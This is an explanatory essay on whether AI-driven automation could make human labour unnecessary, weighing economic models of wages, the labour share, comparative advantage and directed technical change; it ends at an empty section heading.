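# Could the pace and direction of innovation make humans unnecessary?

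## What would it mean for humans to become unnecessary?

Humans would be unnecessary if production, research, defence and government ran as well or better without their work. This is different from being worthless or extinct, just as a retired teacher still has worth when her school no longer needs her. Some economists and AI researchers argue that technology could make humans unnecessary without anyone choosing this outcome, because firms save money, AI developers win customers and states gain strength each time they adopt technology that relies less on people. Others think this argument misunderstands how economies work or treats human choices as if they were beyond human control.

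### Four senses of "unnecessary"

People are useful to a society in several ways, and machines could take over one of them without taking over the others. Workers produce goods and services, inventors come up with new techniques and ideas, and soldiers and administrators defend the state and carry out its decisions. Voters and customers can give or withhold the consent that governments and companies need.

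People can be unnecessary in one role and still needed in another. Pensioners are mostly unnecessary as workers, yet parties court their votes and shops stock what they like. Lords depended on serfs for food but never asked for their consent. Drones could make soldiers redundant in a country whose farms and hospitals still needed human workers. The law can also reserve a post for a person long after a machine could fill it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) notes that judges, lawmakers and company officers must at present be natural persons. He expects some doctors and lawyers to end up as a "human veneer", passing on advice that an AI produced.

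AI's abilities in late 2026 show that it can be far better at inventing than at ordinary work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports him saying that he pointed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September. But the best AI agent in 2026 completed only 15.8% of a test set of freelance projects to the standard of a paying client, according to the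 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, up from 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025.

So a society might stop needing human mathematicians while still needing people to edit its videos. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* allows that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding. But a sixfold rise in under eight months is fast, so we can't assume the gap will remain.

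In practice, people who lose one role may lose another as a result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes partly on purpose, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting, and partly without trying, because those systems run on human labour and eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. Someone who loses her wage also loses most of her ability to buy things, and consumer spending is about 70% of US national output. The paper's title refers to what might follow, a loss of human influence through many small replacements, without a takeover by machines.

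### Four terms from economics

A *task* is one piece of work, and a *job* is a bundle of tasks. A barista's job, for example, includes taking orders, steaming milk and wiping tables. A machine that steams the milk takes over one of these tasks, but the barista still has a job.

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose one barista makes 40 cups an hour and two make 70. The second barista's marginal product is 30 cups. If each cup brings in $1 after the cost of beans and milk, hiring her is worth $30 an hour to the café, which loses money if it pays her more. In a competitive market, wages settle around that figure. Labour's marginal product can be tiny even where labour as a whole is vital. In Korinek's account, the marginal human was dispensable in this narrow sense before the Industrial Revolution, because land was scarce and the population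 grew until one more worker added only enough to keep that worker alive. That changed only in the last couple of centuries, when machinery made labour the scarce input and average pay rose to about twenty times subsistence.

The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and, increasingly, computing power. If the café has $1,000 left each day after paying its suppliers and spends $600 of it on wages, its labour share is 60%. The US labour share has stayed close to 60% for more than a century, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

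An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person acting, who therefore ignores it. For example, smoke from a café's coffee roaster drifts into the flats upstairs and dirties the neighbours' laundry. The café doesn't pay for the extra washing, so it roasts more coffee than it would if it did.

### Rate and direction

The pace of innovation is how fast new techniques appear and improve. The direction of innovation is which techniques appear, and especially whether they replace workers or make them more useful. *Automation* means a machine takes over a task that a person did. *Augmentation* means a tool makes a person more productive at a task she still does. Innovation can also create *new tasks*, which are new kinds of work that need people, at least at first.

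Statistics on output per worker don't distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them do more. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, showed why in a 1983 chapter reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015). His example is a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators that gradually installs automatic switchboards while the number of calls stays the same. Calls per operator rise every year, reach a spectacular level when one operator is left, and become infinite when she goes. A better manual switchboard would also have raised calls per operator, but the exchange would still have needed operators, though fewer of them unless people made more calls.

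The direction of innovation determines whether work still involves people, and its pace determines how long they have to adapt if it doesn't. Farming employed roughly 25–30% of American workers in the early 1930s and 2–3% by 1982, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Over fifty years, much of that change could happen through children choosing different jobs from their parents. If it happened in five years, it would displace people in mid-career who had mortgages to pay.

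### How an outcome can arrive without anyone choosing it

In November 2026, reports circulated of an interview with Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thought it very likely that nearly all humans would become unemployable. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, replied that workers lose their jobs to AI only when someone decides that replacing them is profitable, which is "an entirely human decision". He is right about each decision, but a series of human decisions can lead to an outcome that none of the deciders wanted, and game theory has a standard model of how this happens.

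Two supermarket chains, for example, can each keep their cashiers or automate their tills. If both keep their cashiers, each earns $10 million a year. If only one automates, it cuts prices and takes the other's customers. If both automate, both have paid for the machines and cut prices, but neither has gained customers. The table gives yearly profit in millions of dollars, chain A's first and chain B's second.

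| | B keeps cashiers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps cashiers** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A automates** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its cashiers, A earns 14 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If B automates, A earns 6 by automating and 2 by keeping its cashiers. A earns more by automating whatever B does, so automating is a *dominant strategy*. The same is true for B, so both automate and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their cashiers.

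This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, a prosecutor gives two prisoners in separate cells the same kind of choice, between confessing and keeping silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation of defecting alone (14 here), R is the reward for joint restraint (10), P is the punishment for joint defection (6), and S is the sucker's payoff for restraining oneself alone (2). A player doesn't have to be greedy to defect, and needs to know only its own payoffs.

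The model proves less than people sometimes conclude from it, partly because the table leaves out everyone except the two chains. A trap for the chains can be good or bad for the world as a whole. Cashiers lose their jobs, which is an externality for the chains, while shoppers get cheaper groceries. In the original story, the prosecutor does very well.

Playing the game repeatedly also changes the incentives. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that when play has no fixed end, cooperating until the other side defects, and then defecting forever, is a stable strategy. With the numbers above, a chain that defects gets 14 once and 6 every year after, while one that keeps cooperating gets 10 every year. The chain does at least as well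 by cooperating if it values next year's dollar at least half as much as this year's. Two patient rivals who can watch each other should easily meet that condition. The threat of retaliation is no longer an effective deterrent when there are fifty rivals, or when one good year is enough to bankrupt the competitor.

Real payoffs may not follow this pattern, and tills are an awkward example of it. Zawya's February 2026 column *How fast can AI change the workplace?* observes that self-checkout has been around for years without eliminating cashiers, and attributes this to people liking a human touch. Where enough customers will pay for that, a firm that holds back from automating is no longer at a disadvantage.

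### From Butler to Joy

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, and asked where machinery was heading. His answer, much of it tongue in cheek, was that people were building their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, subordinate but well kept. People would still be necessary, since machines could not reproduce without them, but Butler saw that people had an interest in ending even the machines' dependence on them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

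Leontief compared workers to horses replaced by tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on testimony to Congress, and developed the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). He argued that any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced. Accepting lower pay would only delay replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, because tractors keep improving and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat. Whether people really are like horses is a question for the economics of full automation. Leontief saw one large difference, that horses could not vote. If they had been able to join a party, he wrote, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget.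 For people, he proposed shorter working hours combined with income from outside the labour market.

Leontief's forecast has a mixed record. US unemployment did not rise steadily after 1982. Conversable Economist lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5% or lower, and finds the damage in unequal wages instead. Leontief also thought technology would not replace creative imagination, which he considered essential to progress in art and science. That exception looks much weaker after the mathematics of autumn 2026.

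Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quoted at length a passage that had disturbed him before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching them off would be suicide, although humanity never deliberately hands over power and the machines never seize it. If a small elite does keep control, he wrote, the masses become "superfluous". Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought taxes on robot labour could delay that, perhaps for a long while. Joy himself most feared self-replicating technology in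 the hands of individuals, but he also named two forces relevant to this question, financial reward and global competition.

Kulveit and colleagues revived the question in 2025, restating it for economies, cultures and states together. Accounts like theirs have since drawn criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

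### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writers supply an argument with five steps. The sections that follow test each in turn.

1. **Machines could do the work.** AI and robots become able to do practically everything people do in production, research, defence and government, at a lower cost.
2. **Invention leans towards replacing people.** Those who fund and build technology have more to gain from automation than from augmentation or new tasks.
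3. **Competition punishes restraint.** A firm, developer or state that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't.
4. **The change outruns adjustment.** Workers, schools and laws cannot adapt as fast as machines improve.
5. **People whom nobody needs lose income and influence.** Wages dry up, and the bargaining power that came with being useful goes with them.

Some informed people reject each of these premises, or accept one and deny that it matters. In the October 2026 essay *Stop Talking about AI Job Loss and Take Productivity Seriously*, Hanania grants the first premise in its most extreme form, that machines are better and cheaper at everything, but still holds that there will always be work. According to the Zawya column, the fourth is doubtful because contracts, union rules, politics and worries about staff morale could all delay mass replacement.

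The argument requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should put the chance of all five at about 33%. But the premises are not independent. Very rapid progress in AI would make the first and fourth more likely together, and fierce competition would both push investors towards automation and punish those who abstain. The argument could also hold in part, since a great many people could still lose their income if machines could do only nine tenths of the work and premises two to five were true. The fifth premise determines whether people whose work is no longer necessary would live like retirees or share the fate of horses after engines replaced them.

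## If machines could do all work, what would human labour be worth?

If machines could do practically everything that people do at work, human labour would still be worth something, according to the economists who have modelled this case. Machines cost something to run, and a person who does a job saves that cost. The economists disagree about how large the saving would be and whether anyone could live on it.

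### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a recipe for turning computing power, or *compute*, into any kind of useful work. A country could know how to automate every job and still own too few chips to replace more than a small part of its workforce.

In his model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

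X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one worker. If machines can't do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that robots use as part of compute. For work that seems to need a human touch, he assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of one. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a human.

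*Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests this category includes hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics.

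A toy economy with invented numbers shows how the model works. A hundred people produce only delivered meals. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery, so both tasks are bottlenecks. Without machines, 50 people cook and 50 deliver. They produce 50 meals an hour, and each person earns half a meal an hour.

Then machines learn to cook, using one unit of compute for each hour of cooking. If there is plenty of compute, all 100 people can deliver, and output doubles to 100 meals. Only delivery workers are now scarce, so each earns nearly a whole meal an hour. Extra compute is useless because nobody is free to deliver more meals.

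Finally, machines learn to deliver, using three units of compute for each hour of delivery. A meal made entirely by machines takes four units. Each person who delivers saves three units, which is enough for machines to make another three quarters of a meal. With 400 units of compute, output is

(400 + 3 × 100) / 4 = 175 meals an hour

and the wage is 0.75 meals.

When only people could deliver, more compute was useful only if there were more people to go with it. Now the contributions of people and compute are added together, so either can increase output alone. Restrepo proves that this happens once machines can do all the bottleneck work, under any production technology with constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output).

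Machines deliver meals as well as cook them, even though they are relatively better at cooking, because 100 people can deliver only 100 meals an hour. If compute kept growing and machines only cooked, the extra meals would go undelivered. To keep growing, an economy has to expand all its bottlenecks together. The supply of people doesn't grow with the supply of chips, so some compute has to go to every bottleneck.

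Wages stay positive because each delivery by a person frees three units of scarce compute, but those three units are worth 0.75 meals however much compute there is. When compute grows from 4,000 units to 40,000, output rises from 1,075 meals to 10,075, and workers' share falls from 7% to 0.7%. Workers are no poorer, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

Supplementary work has a ceiling on its pay too. Suppose replacing a guitarist for an hour would take 20 units of compute, which could make five meals instead. If guitarists earn the value of two meals an hour, they aren't worth automating, but if richer audiences bid their pay above five, they are. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report in Fortune, leads with the jobs that would not be worth automating. Restrepo raises the possibility that people would keep doing much of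 today's work, but they would keep it because they do it cheaply, which limits how far their pay could rise.

### How small the labour share could get

Restrepo's model puts a ceiling on the labour share:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy and H is the compute it would take to replicate the whole workforce. Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's computing power that range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If there are 4 billion workers and replicating each one takes 10^16 operations per second, H is 4 × 10^25 operations per second.

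| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling at 10^16 per worker | Ceiling at 10^18 per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 50% | 99% |
| 10^27 | 4% | 80% |
| 10^30 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

The first row is close to the present. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22 in 2025. At 10^16 per worker, that would replace a million people. The ceiling on workers' share of income is then almost 100%, which has no effect on an economy where they get about 60%. Compute would have to double about 12 times to reach the second row.

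These calculations use the brain's computing power only as a proxy. H depends on how much compute a machine needs to do someone's job, which may have little to do with how much computing that person's brain does. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a basic arithmetic operation takes a computer one step and probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. If machines could do a typical job with a thousandth of the low brain estimate, the ceiling would already be about 80% at 10^22. Lichtenberg's report gives 10^18 for all human brains combined, whereas Restrepo's chapter gives that figure as the top of the range for one brain.

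A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, where they would work and earn as people did before. In a competitive economy, employers would have to pay at least that much to keep them. The meal economy fits this, since the wage starts at 0.5 meals and ends at 0.75.

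### What the model leaves out

The wage in the meal economy was also close to 1 at the intermediate stage, before machines could deliver meals. Some work is already automated today, so workers have more reason to care about the step from partial to full automation, which Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover. In *Discussion*, a comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it unclear whether that step would benefit workers. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

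They also object that growth may depend on things that neither people nor compute can supply, such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if other scarce resources matter, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them with everyone outside. He expects AGI to help by expanding the supply of land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms also have limits. Even when a machine can do a job, it may cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already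 perform, which estimated that employing people would make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

These are good reasons to expect a slower transition, but most of them don't change the eventual outcome. The discussants even make Restrepo's result easier to reach by showing that an economy could grow without limit once machines can do enough kinds of work, even if they can never do the rest. People could then keep some jobs and still be unnecessary for growth.

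### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can live. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that pay could fall below it, because some inputs are both essential and fixed in supply. He starts from a standard production function,

Y = A · L^a · K^b

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. Production also needs land. Since nobody can make more land, doubling labour and capital gives less than double the output, and a + b is less than 1. The wage is labour's marginal product:

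wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

If AGI can do anything a worker can, every running copy counts as extra labour.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and labour and capital both grow 100-fold, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4) × 100^0.3, which is 0.63, so it falls by 37%. Technology would have to improve by 58% to cancel the fall, which would take 23 years with productivity growth of 2% a year. The wage falls further if AI multiplies faster than the factories, roads and railways it works with. If labour grows 100-fold and capital doesn't grow at all, the wage falls by 84%.

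Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, since AGI would speed up invention too. But he doesn't expect this to last, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, nothing would offset the effect of scarce land on wages.

Scarce land held wages near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution too, but when wages fell below that level, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. An AI needs only energy and hardware, so it could keep working for much less than a person needs to survive. Growing numbers of AIs could bid up the price of land until people's wages no longer covered their food.

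Korinek puts average pay at about twenty times subsistence. With the exponents above and no technical progress, labour and capital would have to grow together about ten-trillion-fold to cut wages to subsistence. If labour grew alone, about 1,800-fold would be enough. A fall that large within decades would therefore probably require AI to grow much faster than the rest of the capital stock. The result also depends heavily on how much land matters. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.2, growth of about 22,000-fold in both labour and capital would be enough.

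Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He did not derive these estimates from his equations. He allows for rules that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

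Restrepo's chapter is less opposed to this than it looks. He finds that the total of wages and land rents would not fall, even with land in fixed supply. But wages could collapse while rents rose, which would leave tenants worse off.

### Comparative advantage

The most common reply to these worries is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

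In Smith's main example, an AI using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also relies on people and AI having different constraints, time for people and compute for AI.

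The example is correct, but the $2,000 may fall. With more compute, AI engineers finish the most valuable projects and move on to less valuable ones. Once the next project is worth less than $1,000, the compute is better used to see patients. If the value of that compute eventually fell to $100, an AI appointment would cost $100, and a human appointment that did a fifth as much good could hardly cost more than $20.

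Smith answers that abundant AI makes society richer, and richer people demand more of what AI produces, so the value of its best uses goes up "without limit". Restrepo's model contradicts this. In the meal economy, a unit of compute makes a quarter of a meal whatever the size of the economy. More generally, Restrepo finds that the price of compute settles at a constant once machines can do all the bottleneck work. Smith would be right only if some use of AI kept growing more valuable however much compute people put into it.

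A second difficulty is that comparative advantage determines who should do which job but does little to determine pay. Barnett points out that the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 reply to the writer David Oks, adds that it doesn't determine the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable.

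Smith accepts much of this. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not guaranteed, and that his argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, such as a shortage of chips. He notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which might keep compute scarce. But people also need energy and land. If more energy meant more AI, AI's owners could outbid everyone else for fuel and food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before people starve, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws may well work, but people would then depend on them for protection, and comparative advantage would help only as long as the laws kept enough land and energy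 available for people.

### Are people like horses?

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but engines still replaced them. Leontief used their fate as a warning to workers. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did.

He argues that engines were close to *perfect substitutes* for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses at every task. AI's advantage over people is uneven. It might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, which leaves room for people to specialise. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, so he thinks people and AI are unlikely to be perfect ones.

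This is a fair objection to Barnett's equations, which treat every AI as an extra worker. It is weaker against Restrepo, whose α differs between kinds of work, as Tabarrok says it should. In the meal economy, one unit of compute replaces a cook and three units replace a delivery worker, yet the wage stops at 0.75 meals. Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, each additional hour of human work saves a fixed amount of compute, and uneven ability affects only the size of that saving.

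Tabarrok's next reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. This has been very important for wages so far, but a robot can drive a tractor too. New tools will keep raising the value of a human driver only if they raise the value of all work, including the robot's, or if the person adds something the robot can't. The first is possible, since wages rise with technology in the version of Restrepo's model where machines also do science, although labour's share of income still shrinks.

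Tabarrok's best reason is that people own the machines. Horses had no money, so when engines made the economy richer, nobody spent the gains on behalf of horses. People could spend the income from AI on things that other people make. How much they would spend this way depends on who owns the AI and what the owners like to buy. Tabarrok warns that robots with human-like intelligence might replace many workers without making society much richer, or that people might spend most of their time and money in virtual worlds full of status goods made by AI. He also grants that workers can produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls fast enough.

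### Wages could rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They divide work into small tasks that need different amounts of compute, and machines take over the simplest tasks first. Production requires a mix of tasks, and doing more of one does not easily make up for doing less of another.

Early automation tends to raise wages in this model. Machines do some tasks cheaply, workers concentrate on the others, and those human tasks become more valuable because everything else is plentiful. As automation continues, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and eventually this crowding lowers wages more than automation raises them. Labour remains scarcer than capital as long as each human task has fewer workers than each automated task has machines. With ten units of capital for every worker, this holds until machines can do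 ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

In one of their calculations with that much capital, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, even though roughly a tenth of tasks still need people. So rising wages, even late in automation, are weak evidence that a collapse isn't coming.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios in which capital grows over time.

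| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
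| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the dates are illustrative. The last scenario is the most instructive because the same people live through a collapse in wages and a recovery. Wages recover when investment catches up with automation, because there is then so much capital that labour becomes scarce again in the tasks only people can do. But nine years is a long time to be out of work, and the recovery depends on machines never being able to do the long tail of tasks.

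Fixed resources make the outlook worse, as Barnett would expect. If a resource such as land or minerals accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Faster invention has the opposite effect.

The fall could be gradual or sudden. In Restrepo's account, it is gradual if compute is scarce, because firms automate a task only as chips become available and workers have time to move. If chips are plentiful but the algorithm for a task is missing, firms adopt one as soon as somebody finds it. The last workers to be automated may earn a large premium until then and suddenly lose it.

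### Work that only people can do

Human labour would keep its value if machines could never do certain essential work, and physical work is one candidate. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Joy quoted, observed that tasks people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room, can take computers far more processing than tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

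Bara adds it to Restrepo's model. He splits the economy into cognitive and physical work and supposes that

output = cognitive work^(1−β) × physical work^β

If α is infinite for some essential physical work, workers get a share β of income forever, however much compute there is. If β is 0.5, they get half. People also keep some physical work if compute stops growing before robots become affordable. But if α is very large but finite and compute keeps growing, robots eventually take over the physical work and the labour share goes to zero as before.

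An infinite α is implausible. Human bodies do physical work on roughly 100 watts, so a machine that does the same seems physically possible. A lasting limit on compute or energy is more plausible, and Moravec's paradox could easily give manual workers some extra years before machines replace them.

The other candidate is work that customers want a person to do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for. Bara's algebra also applies here. If people always spent 5% of their income on work that had to be done by humans, workers would receive 5% of national income, and their pay would grow with the economy. Workers in the United States now receive about 60%, so the economy would have to grow twelvefold before total pay returned to its present level, after which workers would be better off than today.

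Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, "nostalgic jobs". If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. But society's preference for people in these jobs might weaken. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, for example, it would be hard to tell a defendant that she must have a human judge.

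### Do customers prefer human-made goods?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this with a small market for computer games. They recruited 1,025 people in the United States for three studies between July and September. In the first, 296 people designed games and then bought each other's. Each designer started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and had three rounds to instruct an AI coding agent to improve it. For the second, they recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, to do the same. In the third, 549 new people only bought games.

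For the AI-made games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions and the same coding agent carried them out. The model couldn't play or revise the game, which put it at a disadvantage. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A random price then determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

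In the first study, buyers would pay an average of $0.47 for an AI-made game and $0.37 for one designed by a person. They rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished. Professionals' games got higher quality ratings than amateurs' games, but lower ratings than the AI's. No small group of exceptional human designers stood out at the top, although one might have expected the best of hundreds of different people to beat one model given the same prompt repeatedly.

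Labelling games by who designed them made no detectable difference to the AI's lead. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. Without labels, buyers couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human games 58%.

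The designers didn't expect this. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Most designers had enjoyed the work, and 81% were at least moderately proud of their games. If that overconfidence is common, people in creative jobs may not look for other work until they have lost customers.

The experiment gives designers little reason to hope that a "human-made" label will protect them, but it covers a narrow kind of product. The games took minutes to make, and buyers played them for about a minute and didn't know the designers. Every human designer also used an AI coding agent, so buyers were never offered a game made without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far the results apply to music and books, where a few stars dominate, and they think buyers might care more if they knew the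 producer. A mother, for example, will go to hear her daughter play the violin even though better recordings are available.

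## Why is technology built to replace workers or to assist them?

Companies build technology to replace workers rather than assist them when replacing them is more profitable. That depends on wages, the cost of machines and the number of customers for each kind of technology. Some economists think the incentive to replace workers weakens as automation spreads, because automation makes labour cheaper. Others think this effect is weak or would stop once machines could learn new jobs as fast as people.

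### Inventors follow profit

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive than the others, people invent ways to use less of it. If wages rise and the price of machines doesn't, inventors should look for ways to save labour. Economists tried to model this in the 1960s, but according to Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014), their models couldn't explain how anyone would profit from inventing. Newer models of *directed technical change* explain the profit by assuming that inventors hold a monopoly on the machines they design, and so design whatever earns the most.

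Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces that steer these inventors. The *price effect* favours tools for scarce workers, because what those workers make is expensive. The *market-size effect* favours tools for common workers, because more people can use them. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, multiply the two together. If both groups of workers start with equally good technology, and research is equally hard for both, then

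relative profit = price term × ratio of workers

Suppose a country has four workers without degrees for every graduate. If employers can easily swap one group for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the price term is 1/2, so tools for non-graduates are 1/2 × 4 = 2 times as profitable as tools for graduates. If swapping is hard (an elasticity of 0.5), the non-graduates' output is so cheap that the price term drops to 1/16, and tools for them are only 1/16 × 4 = 1/4 as profitable as tools for graduates.

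Those tools all help somebody work. Hémous and Olsen point out that when the choice is between automating old work and inventing new work, the market-size effect disappears, because both inventions serve the same market. Only the price effect remains, so the choice depends on how much a worker costs compared with a machine. This is close to Hicks's idea. Acemoglu suggests that the large wage increases in continental Europe in the 1970s may have pushed technology towards capital in this way.

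### How cheaper labour could slow automation

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models a contest between automation and the creation of new tasks. In an example with 100 tasks, machines do the 40 oldest. If inventors automate five more, machines do 45. If inventors also create five new tasks, which people do at first, these make the five oldest obsolete, so machines are back to 40. People keep the same share of tasks as long as inventors automate tasks and create new ones at the same rate.

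Wages can keep the two kinds of technology advancing at the same pace. In this example with invented numbers, a product's yearly profit is 600 divided by its unit cost, because cheaper products attract more customers. A person can make an old product in one hour, or a machine can make it for $20. A person can make a new product in half an hour, but machines can't make it yet.

| | Wage of $30 | Wage of $24 |
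|---|---|---|
| Profit on an old product made by a person | 20 | 25 |
| Profit on an old product made by a machine | 30 | 30 |
| Profit on a new product made by a person | 40 | 50 |
| **Gain from automating an old product** | 10 | 5 |
| **Gain from replacing a machine-made product with a new one** | 10 | 20 |

At a wage of $30 an hour, inventors gain as much from automating work as from inventing new work. If a burst of automation puts people out of work, they compete for the remaining jobs until the wage falls, say to $24. The gain from automating then halves, and the gain from inventing new work doubles. Inventors switch to inventing new work, which raises the demand for labour again.

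### When the correction fails

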